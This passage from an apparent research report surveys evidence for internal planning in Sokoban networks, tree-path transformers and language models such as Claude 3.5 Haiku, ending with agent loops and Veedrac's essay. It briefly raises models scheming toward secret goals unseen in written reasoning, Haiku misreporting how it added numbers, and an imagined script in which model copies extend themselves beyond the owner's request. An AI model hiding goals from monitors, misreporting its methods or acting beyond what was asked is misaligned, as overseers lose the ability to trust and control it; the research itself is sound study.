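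*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar mistake in the newer network. White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn near White's own king that seemed unrelated to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects that pawn, while leaving the pawn on the board, raised it to 90.6%. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence. This analysis covers one position, so it can't show how common the problem is.

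The forgotten puzzles show that an internal algorithm can be real and affect a network's probabilities without determining which move the network plays. Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed that it controlled the output would have wrongly predicted the network's move in all 8,648 puzzles, including roughly 2,000 mates in two. Yet from the moves alone, one could have wrongly concluded that the network had no trace of the solutions. Those solutions can also reappear when the network is part of a larger system, as when the complete Leela engine plays the right move in forgotten puzzles after enough tree search. The engine needs more search than it would if it took its initial move preferences from the second-to-last layer.

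## Planning in networks trained on puzzles

Leela learned from the results of a search, so its look-ahead may partly reflect its training targets. Researchers have found clearer signs of planning in a much smaller network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards alone.

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the player has lost the level. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also block the way to the others, so it helps to work out the consequences of a push before making it. *SokoBench* (2026), a test of language models on the game, notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which implies that no known method solves every level quickly as levels get larger. That result concerns boards of unlimited size, so it doesn't prove that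 small boards require planning.

### A network with no built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes. They rewarded it for putting boxes on targets and for finishing a level. They did not give it the rules of the game, a tree search or examples of good play.

The network has three layers that keep a memory from one move to the next. Before each move, it runs all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Each layer's memory has the same shape as the board, with 32 numbers per square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares, like a map laid over the board. The three layers have 96 channels in total.

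After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. Three networks whose structure imitates a planning algorithm solved between 56% and 84%. But an ordinary deep network with no memory between moves solved 96%, so a high success rate is weak evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues also tested whether the network performs better with extra computation before its first move. They made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network continued to run. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped memory, did not improve. Search could explain the improvement, but so could heuristics that need several passes to reach an answer.

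### Reading and editing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. They trained probes to read two things about every square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all
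- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if at all

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square and had 160 adjustable weights, so it could hardly have computed a route by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board directly. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow.

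The paths grew over several ticks, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grew at once. In some levels, a direct but impossible route appeared first and a longer one then replaced it. In others, the network changed which box would go to which target. Making the player stand still for five steps gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate.

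To test whether these paths control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activations so that the probe would read "never" on the short route and an arrow toward the long route at the start of that route. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this worked 90% to 99% of the time for the player's route and 56% to 81% for a box's route. Random changes of similar size worked between 4% and 34% of the time on average, with large differences between runs.

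These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested edits on difficult levels. Their probe could predict box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed its movement as intended 49% of the time on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked, because the network tended not to follow edits that would have trapped the box. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

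The same study suggests why extra thinking time helps. The network sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo, and its internal plan changes 60% faster while it circles. On levels where placing the first box can block the rest, it tended to push that box onto a target about four steps too early, and six extra thinking steps prevented the mistake.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans. They did not show the agents the paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung had co-written. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of that paper's 11 main findings. They were better at finding information that probes can read than at editing it, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. Bush and colleagues had supported that claim mainly with pictures of the plan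 as it formed, though better evidence came from the network's weights.

### How a route forms

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network from the 2024 study plans. They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold pieces of a route. For instance, a "box right" channel has a high value on every square from which the network will push a box to the right. A researcher can therefore read the plan from these channels without a probe.

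They tested these labels by erasing the values the channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%. Changing the values in the box channels redirected the network's next action in 86.3% of cases.

The network builds and uses a route as follows:

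1. Weights that read the board put positive values in the path channels near boxes and targets.
2. Kernels, which are small grids of weights that the network applies at every square, extend each piece of route by one square at a time. Some extend it forward from a box and others backward from a target. The kernels for turning a corner are weaker than those for going straight, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
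3. Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values that stop a route from running through them.
4. If a route reaches a dead end, the kernels carry the negative values back along it and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
5. If a box could leave a square in two directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger remains.
6. Other channels work out where the player must walk to make the pushes, and extract the next move.

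The fifth step can turn a small difference into a clear choice. In an invented example, "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5. At each tick, each channel adds half its own value and subtracts half the other's. After one tick the values are 0.65 and 0.45, and after four they are 1.35 and −0.25. In a level with two equally good routes, one route quickly displaced the other in the same way. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

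The researchers also tested the fourth step. On one large level, a path growing back from the target passed a useful turning and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall, and a new path grew from the turning until it met the one from the box. When the researchers forced the values near the wall to be positive, the network kept a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, similar changes prevented the loss of a path in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves. The figure was 48.9% in channels for the next ten or so moves, where paths also disappear because rivals suppress them.

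The mechanism resembles the earlier grid program that numbers cells outward from the goal, but it stores directions instead of distances and works from both ends. The network fails on boards much larger than those in training because the values fade before the routes from the two ends meet. Strengthening the weights that maintain and extend routes let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

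Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also developed the suppression between directions. However, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels or explain how the network switches between boxes. Moving the player by one square sometimes changed the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### A transformer that climbs trees

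Transformers have no memory that runs repeatedly like this, but they can also learn to work backward from a goal. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million weights to find paths in trees. A tree is a set of connected points with exactly one path from its root to any other point. The model received a shuffled list of the connections in a 16-point tree, plus the root and a goal, and had to write out the path between them. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

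Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and the goal is E. The first layer labels each point with the name of the point that leads to it. The second layer looks up E and finds B. The third looks up B and finds A, the root. The path therefore runs through B, so the model outputs B next. With six layers, the model can trace back through up to five connections in this way before it outputs anything.

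Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping a layer's output between trees that shared the point the layer should have found. If the account is right, the swap should make no difference, and performance hardly changed for paths of up to five connections. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other points in parallel, stores the resulting pieces of path at input positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins pieces that overlap. Replacing these stored pieces had no effect on performance for paths of four connections or fewer, but a large effect for paths longer than five. When these methods don't find a path, the model is more likely to choose next points that aren't dead ends.

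This report earlier gave a reason to doubt that gradient descent would discover such a procedure, which was that training might not be able to reach it. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that training can succeed in a simpler setting, where a one-layer model finds paths in trees by writing out every step. The proof does not cover a model that follows several connections up the tree within a single forward pass.

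### Do these networks search?

A search generates several candidates, evaluates them and chooses by score. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network does not search. They had not found competing plans held at the same time or a separate estimate of each plan's value. The benefit of thinking time also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined on the same levels. The 2025 study did find competing routes, and that the strength of a route's activations acts as its score. A probe for a separate value could easily have missed this.

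The table applies the three requirements to the networks in this section, and to Leela for comparison.

| Mechanism | Several candidates | Evaluation | Choice by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network, route of a box | Yes, including partial routes | Partial: dead ends lose strength, but no known estimate of each complete plan's outcome | Yes, the stronger route suppresses its rival |
| Tree transformer, climbing from the goal | No, only one point leads to each point | No | No |
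| Tree transformer, last resort | Yes, the possible next points | Crude: whether each is a dead end | Yes |
| Leela, single forward pass | Yes, possible first moves | Partial: later moves affect the scores, but no demonstrated comparison of final positions | Yes |

The tree transformer's most sophisticated mechanism, climbing from the goal, fails the test because the task never requires a choice between routes. It is still planning, since a represented goal determines the next step. The model's crude last resort technically passes because it compares options, but it doesn't check whether any of them leads to the goal.

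Taufeeque and colleagues go further and describe the Sokoban network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They argue that it has an internal planning process and a learned measure of value. That measure differs from the training objective, which deducted 0.1 points for every step. In one test, they gave the network two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter needed two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shorter one because both start from nothing. This is a harmless real example of a trained system using a measure that only correlated with the training objective.

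The description is reasonable if competing pieces of route count as candidates and the strength of their activations counts as a represented objective. A stricter reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition would require the network to compare the predicted results of different plans, and there is less evidence that it does this. Such a comparison would matter most in choosing which box to move first, because much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes blocking one another. How the network makes that choice remains unexplained.

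### From one puzzle to general systems

The Sokoban results show that training on rewards can produce a network with an internal plan that controls its actions, even if nobody builds in a planner. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning in levels where walls appear or disappear during play, a small version of the closed bridge. These results support premise 2 of the catastrophe argument as a possibility, but they don't show how often such planning arises or how strong it becomes in systems trained for other work.

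Sokoban is also a favourable case for learned planning. Its varied layouts and irreversible mistakes make memorized responses less useful, as do the randomized mazes in which even Vendrov thought a network might learn to search. The network's board-shaped memory and repeated ticks suit a procedure that extends routes one square at a time. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network without that memory, and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

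The planning is narrow in other ways. The Sokoban network's only actions are four moves on a board, and the edits changed its route or next move, not its goal. It has about 1.29 million weights, while large language models have billions and learn mostly from text. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of small language models, distinguishes networks trained for planning from models trained first on ordinary text. Brinkmann and colleagues caution that their result does not show general reasoning ability in transformers.

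*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained with reinforcement learning on a game with a 3 × 3 board. In one position, the model wrote out a plan to force a win and chose the best move, but it described the board with pieces in the wrong places. The paper finds this more consistent with the model relying on features of the prompt than with it searching internally from the actual position.

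## Planning inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token takes one forward pass, and pre-training scores the model only on how well it predicts the next one. This might suggest that the model never prepares for anything further ahead. But the later passes of a transformer can read the activations from earlier tokens, so an error in a later word also leads training to adjust the weights that produced those activations. The next word may also depend on the one after it. Suppose a sentence begins "Someone who handles financial records is", and the next noun should be "accountant" with a probability of 80% or "bookkeeper" with 20%. The probability of "an" is then

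P(an) = sum over nouns of P(noun) × P(an | noun) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

A model that works out the upcoming noun before choosing between "a" and "an" can choose more accurately than one that relies on "a" being more common. Next-word training rewards this much foresight but doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire it.

### Decoding a word, causing it and preparing for it

Researchers make three different claims when they report that a language model plans:

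- **Decoding:** a probe can read a later word from the model's present activations.
- **Forward planning:** a representation of the later word causes the model to write it.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. They argue that decoding future tokens from a model's activations is not enough, because a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Forward planning alone is not enough either. A model completing "The capital of Texas is" may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway, so it did not choose that word to prepare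 for the answer, as backward planning requires.

Some studies nevertheless infer planning from information decoded from a model's activations. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that, when a Llama and a Qwen model generated random samples, their activations contained much less information about tokens further ahead than about nearer ones. The information increased as the models generated more output. The paper interprets this as the models increasingly following a plan, but output that settles into a pattern also becomes easier to predict, even if the model has no plan.

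### The rabbit and the carrot

The best-known evidence for backward planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024. The researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and used it to trace which features influenced a given word. They then changed those features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

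"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

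When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku tended to end the line on "habit", and the rest of the line changed to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also promoted "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal. The researchers next suppressed both planned words, "rabbit" and "habit", and added a feature for "green" from another poem. At the line break, this change could make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, but it had no effect at other tokens.

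In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, injecting "green" produced a line about a meadow. Other successes were more strained, such as a line about a robot that tried to be "helpful and green". One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

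These experiments support all three claims for this model and task. They also match an earlier prediction about general search, that replacing a represented goal should change the whole plan. But they did not show a full search, in which Haiku would draft a line for each candidate ending and compare the results. Haiku had two candidate endings, and its choice presumably depended on how strongly each was active.

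It is also unclear how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their substitute model missed some features. Across all their work, the method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their examples prove that such mechanisms exist but are a biased sample. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments because Haiku's weights are not public.

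### An accountant, but seldom a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same abilities in five open Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. Their simplest task uses sentences like the one about financial records, where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before writing the noun. All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest also wrote "a" in every case that needed "an". Only the 14-billion-weight model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

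In the larger models, features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences the models had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences they had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Amplifying random features didn't help. The changes had almost no effect where "a" was correct, probably because a model can choose the more common article without planning.

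Two explanations of this result do not involve planning. First, the "accountant" feature might resemble the model's internal code for "an", so that it raises the probability of both words. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the feature while freezing all the others. The increase in the probability of "an" disappeared, which means that the feature works largely through other features that promote the article. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. That is harder to believe of their second task, in which the number of dogs falls from five to one and the model has to write "is" before "1". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could do the subtraction but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

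Couplets require a longer plan, and the results were much weaker. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme for about 60% of 985 first lines. It usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it did some forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took the second lines written before and after the change, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish both while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the model had written the changed line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing that line.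 It did equally well with both lines, although the larger models showed a slight trend in the expected direction.

The models sometimes planned a short phrase. A feature for "night", for instance, could become active before the model wrote "in the night". But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own way of preparing for the planned word. Pre-training also does little to penalize a model for not planning. If the model predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still receives "an" as context for predicting the next word. Reinforcement learning on the model's own output might create more pressure to plan, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

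### Where a model keeps the rhyme

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reached a far more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". For pairs of rhymes such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with each rhyme and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single token usually changed the rhyme of the second line. One line from Gemma2 9B changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

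To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second line, then had the model supply a new last word. If the model had written the second line to lead up to a rhyme, the new word should often fit that rhyme even without the first line. This happened more often than chance in every model tested. The researchers found similar effects in question answering, where they could change both the noun in an answer and the "a" or "an" before it.

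The regeneration test has a weakness, which is that a first line about the night tends to produce a second line about the night, and "light" is a natural ending for that line whether or not the model planned it. The steering experiments partly address this by keeping the first line the same, but an average over lines that end in "-ight" may reflect some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

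A more serious question is whether steering changes a plan or only the stored version of the word to be rhymed, since it often acts on the last word of the first line. If a model uses "wing" from the first line whenever it produces a rhyme, making its stored version of "wing" resemble "light" would change the rhyme without affecting any plan. Rewriting the first line could have the same effect.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the last word of the first line of rhyming verse with the line break after it. The study tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme clearly better than a probe one token later. In general text, by contrast, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

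They next patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, such as one with "fear" in place of "fright". Patching at the line break changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where patching the best layer produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions. The effect was near zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those two models, at rates of up to 74% and 86% respectively. Both models evidently keep using that word as they generate text, as Hanna and Ameisen had found in smaller Qwen models.

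In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depends on the last word before the line break in the early layers, and on the line break itself from around layer 30. Five attention heads that copy information from the word to the line break account for about 90% of the effect. Other models lack this shift, including a Llama model more than twice as large, so size alone can't explain the difference. The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui showed that information at the line break can be readable without being used, but they did not test for backward planning, because they measured the effect on the rhyme and not on the words leading up to it.

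### Programs, paths and written reasoning

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that it had planned this ending. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote that word. These features seem to have combined the sound of "grab it" with the sense of compulsion in "had to".

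In Nainani and colleagues' strict test for planning, a feature must promote a specific later token, and suppressing it must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. The same small model still sometimes passed when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens before the "1", when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In another task, suppressing a feature for a later "2" made the model replace a correct formula with an incorrect recursive method.

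The model switched between planning and improvising across similar tasks, and even from one token to the next. A version without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, also planned, but less effectively. The researchers excluded ambiguous cases, such as those where the supposedly planned word was already in the prompt.

Training tasks also affect how far ahead a model prepares. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through networks of points. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between codes from before and after the model started writing:

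I(A; B) = sum over a and b of p(a, b) × log₂ [p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If each code has two equally likely values, it is 1 bit when they always match, about 0.53 bits when they match 90% of the time, and 0 when they are unrelated.

In the grammar task, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but it stayed high in the path task. On short paths, the earlier activations even contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backward from the goal, which the tree transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied does.

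Each path problem had two correct answers and a decoy. When a model trained on next-token prediction gave one correct answer, its earlier activations still held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths the ratio was only 1.45. This suggests that the models keep some information about alternatives, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the information about the unused path might be left over from reading the problem and have played no part in the choice between paths.

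Models that reason in writing before they answer may still have only a short hidden plan. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen3-32B and of a 7-billion-weight model that had learned to reason on their 12 tasks through reinforcement learning. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. In the smaller model, the probe could not predict the answer until the last digit, when its accuracy rose from chance (51%) to 97%.

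On general knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when told not to reason, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a vague impression instead of a finished plan. The activations also predicted the length of the reasoning well on some tasks, but mainly where the reasoning length depended on the length of the question. The study used only probes, which may miss a plan stored in an unfamiliar form. A model that can write down its next step also has less need to work out later steps in advance.

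### Arithmetic by many small rules

Some evidence against general procedures inside language models comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how two Llama3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it, but no single procedure like the column subtraction that children learn.

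One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Suppose it adds one point to every number in that range, and two invented neurons each add a point, one to numbers that end in 8 and the other to numbers between 155 and 165. No single rule identifies the correct answer, 158, but together they give it three points and every other number at most two.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to explain most correct answers, and the researchers could assign 91% of them to recognizable types of rule. Disabling one type reduced accuracy, which started at 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts it applied to and by less on other prompts. This is close to what Vendrov's account of pattern detectors predicts. The rules also developed gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign that they had replaced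 an earlier algorithm.

Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that reads digits individually might learn something different. The models they studied read a number such as 226 as one token, whereas the methods people use depend on separate digits. A calculation with a one-token answer also gives the model no words to prepare in advance. The study is good evidence that models can succeed through a collection of heuristics, but it doesn't contradict the findings about rhymes.

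To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the sum while separately working out that final digits of 6 and 9 give a final 5, then combines the two results to get 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Haiku chose "rabbit" a line in advance but does sums with a few parallel shortcuts, so finding one mechanism in a model is a poor guide to how it handles other tasks.

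### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model | Task | Method | Horizon found | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Couplets | Suppressing and injecting features | One line, in about half of poems | Yes, for the last word and the words before it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion weights | "a" or "an"; couplets | Changing features | The word after next; in couplets, rarely more than a short phrase | Yes, for both, but weak for the words before a rhyme |
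| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32 billion | Couplets; questions | Steering | One line or short answer | Yes, for both |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion | Couplets | Probes and patching | One line from the line break, in Gemma-3-27B only | Yes, for the rhyme only |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | One couplet; 60 programs | Suppressing features | None in the couplet; eight tokens in one program | Yes, for both |
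| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small transformers | Grammar; paths | Mutual information | A few tokens in grammar; most of a path | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion model | 12 reasoning tasks | Probes | About two tokens; the exact answer only near the end | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of planning. Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen3 models on couplets, but the former call planning universal and the latter find little of it. Maar and colleagues test whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a line written for a new rhyme suits that rhyme better than the original line does. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second, for instance if its lines make their rhymes only slightly more likely.

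Haiku and Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet in different ways, and Gemma-3-27B uses information at the line break that Gemma-3-12B does not. Planning generally becomes more common as models in a family get larger, but the Llama results show that size doesn't guarantee it.

Whether a model plans depends at least as much on the task. Choosing "an" requires a model to anticipate only one word, and getting it right immediately improves the next prediction. In a couplet, a model can write most of the line first and look for a rhyme at the end, so planning the whole line brings less benefit. When a model has to find a path through a network, however, a wrong first step can make the goal unreachable. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task instead of developing one general planner.

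### From a planned word to an outcome in the world

Haiku plans some of its couplets, in the sense that a represented goal guides its next steps. It also shows a small version of the behaviour described in premise 2 of the catastrophe argument. When the researchers blocked "rabbit", the model rhymed with "habit" instead, somewhat as the navigation program reached the hospital by the ring road.

The goal, however, is a property of the model's own text. Haiku needs to represent which words rhyme and which phrases lead up to them. It doesn't need to represent a reader, predict what she will do after reading the poem, or choose "rabbit" for its effect on her. The same is true of the model that wrote the program for sorting pairs. Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature that promoted the character "1", and the program failed, but the experiment doesn't show that the model represented passing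 the test and wrote the "1" for that reason.

To show that a model pursues an outcome in the world, researchers would have to find its representation of that outcome and show that changing the representation changes what the model writes to bring the outcome about. None of these studies tested this. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting by tracing the internal causes of a whole action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, instead of those of a single word. They raise the possibility that a model with strong hidden planning could scheme, or work toward secret goals, without revealing this in its written reasoning. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the ability grew with model size, and they recommend monitoring it.

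A rhyme also stops mattering at the end of the line, whereas the catastrophe argument concerns targets that a system pursues across many actions. A model could have a persistent target without planning its sentences in advance, if it chose each one to serve that target. Evidence that a model plans only a short way ahead within a forward pass is therefore only limited reassurance about its behavior over a long task.

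## When the search happens in written reasoning and tool use

A language model can be part of a system that searches and steers even if the model alone does neither. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a hard task in 1% of its attempts. A developer adds a short script that requests 100 independent attempts, runs a perfect check on each and keeps the first that passes. The chance that at least one passes is

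1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634

Making 100 attempts raises the success rate from 1% to about 63% without any change to the model's weights. The script requests candidates, scores them and chooses by score, so the whole system performs a search, but the model only supplies the candidates. A researcher who examined the model's activations during one attempt would find no trace of the other 99.

The gain depends on both assumptions. If the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, it also averages 1%, but extra attempts add nothing. The checker's accuracy also limits the script. Suppose the checker passes every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts, the script has about an 87% chance of finding a program that passes, but roughly half of those programs will be wrong, so the success rate drops to about 44%. A thousand attempts would raise it only to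 about 50%.

### The loop of a tool-using agent

The script can throw away 99 failed programs because they cost nothing but computing time. An agent that sends emails or directs vans can't usually take back its failures, so it has to steer as it goes, which Demski calls control. Such an agent typically works like this:

1. The scaffold gives the model an instruction, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
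2. The model writes some reasoning, which may include a plan, and then a command for one of the tools.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The model processes the longer record and writes its next step, which may revise the plan.
5. The scaffold repeats the cycle until the model declares the task finished or the budget runs out.

Suppose the delivery firm uses an agent like this and tells it to get a van to the hospital as quickly as possible. The model writes that the bridge looks quickest and queries the map tool, which reports that the bridge is closed. In the next round, the record contains both the plan and the closure. The model writes that the ring road takes 27 minutes and the tunnel 35, then sends the driver by the ring road. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the growing text serves as the memory that a single forward pass lacks.

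The whole system meets Flint's definition because it returns to its target after a disturbance, and it meets the definition of search because it compares two routes by a stated measure. If the model had written one plan and repaired it whenever it failed, the system would have steered without searching, like the heat-seeking missile. The objective is a line of text, so changing "hospital" to "airport" redirects the whole system.

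It is less clear whether the model counts as a mesa-optimizer. If a programmer told the model to list routes and compare them, the programmer supplied part of the search. But reinforcement learning can teach a model to write out alternatives and compare them without being told to. In that case, the model has learned the search procedure, even though it needs many forward passes to carry it out.

A written plan is easier to inspect than activations, but it may not control the system. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described adding numbers by a method it had not used. To test whether a plan controls later actions, researchers could edit it and see whether those actions follow the edited version, much as they redirected the Sokoban network by editing its internal routes.

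### A model without wants and a script

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by Veedrac, imagines how such a loop could arise without anyone setting out to build an agent. The language model in the essay has many reassuring limitations, including having no wants, no memory between answers, and only the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought in one forward pass. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it for code to carry out each one, and run the code.

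Veedrac argues that the model could write the script without a hidden motive, as long as it had learned that language models can turn simple ideas into working programs and that a helpful assistant might use one. In the story, the owner doesn't run the script. If it had run, it might have crashed or placed a lot of unwanted orders. In the worst case, one copy of the model writes code to fix the lack of coordination among the copies. Other copies add error handling and a shared database, and the growing tree of programs improves itself while the underlying model stays the same.

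Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from "optimality", or being extremely good at general tasks, because this makes dangerous methods available. An agent is just the most convenient of those methods. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, the model suggests calling another model. If the owner asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology.

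Veedrac acknowledges that the owner's refusal to run the script is a reason for doubt. An agent that wanted the script to run would have made refusing difficult, whereas this model just answers the next question. This makes the model safer, but only while people keep refusing, and the loop described above is designed to run the model's commands.

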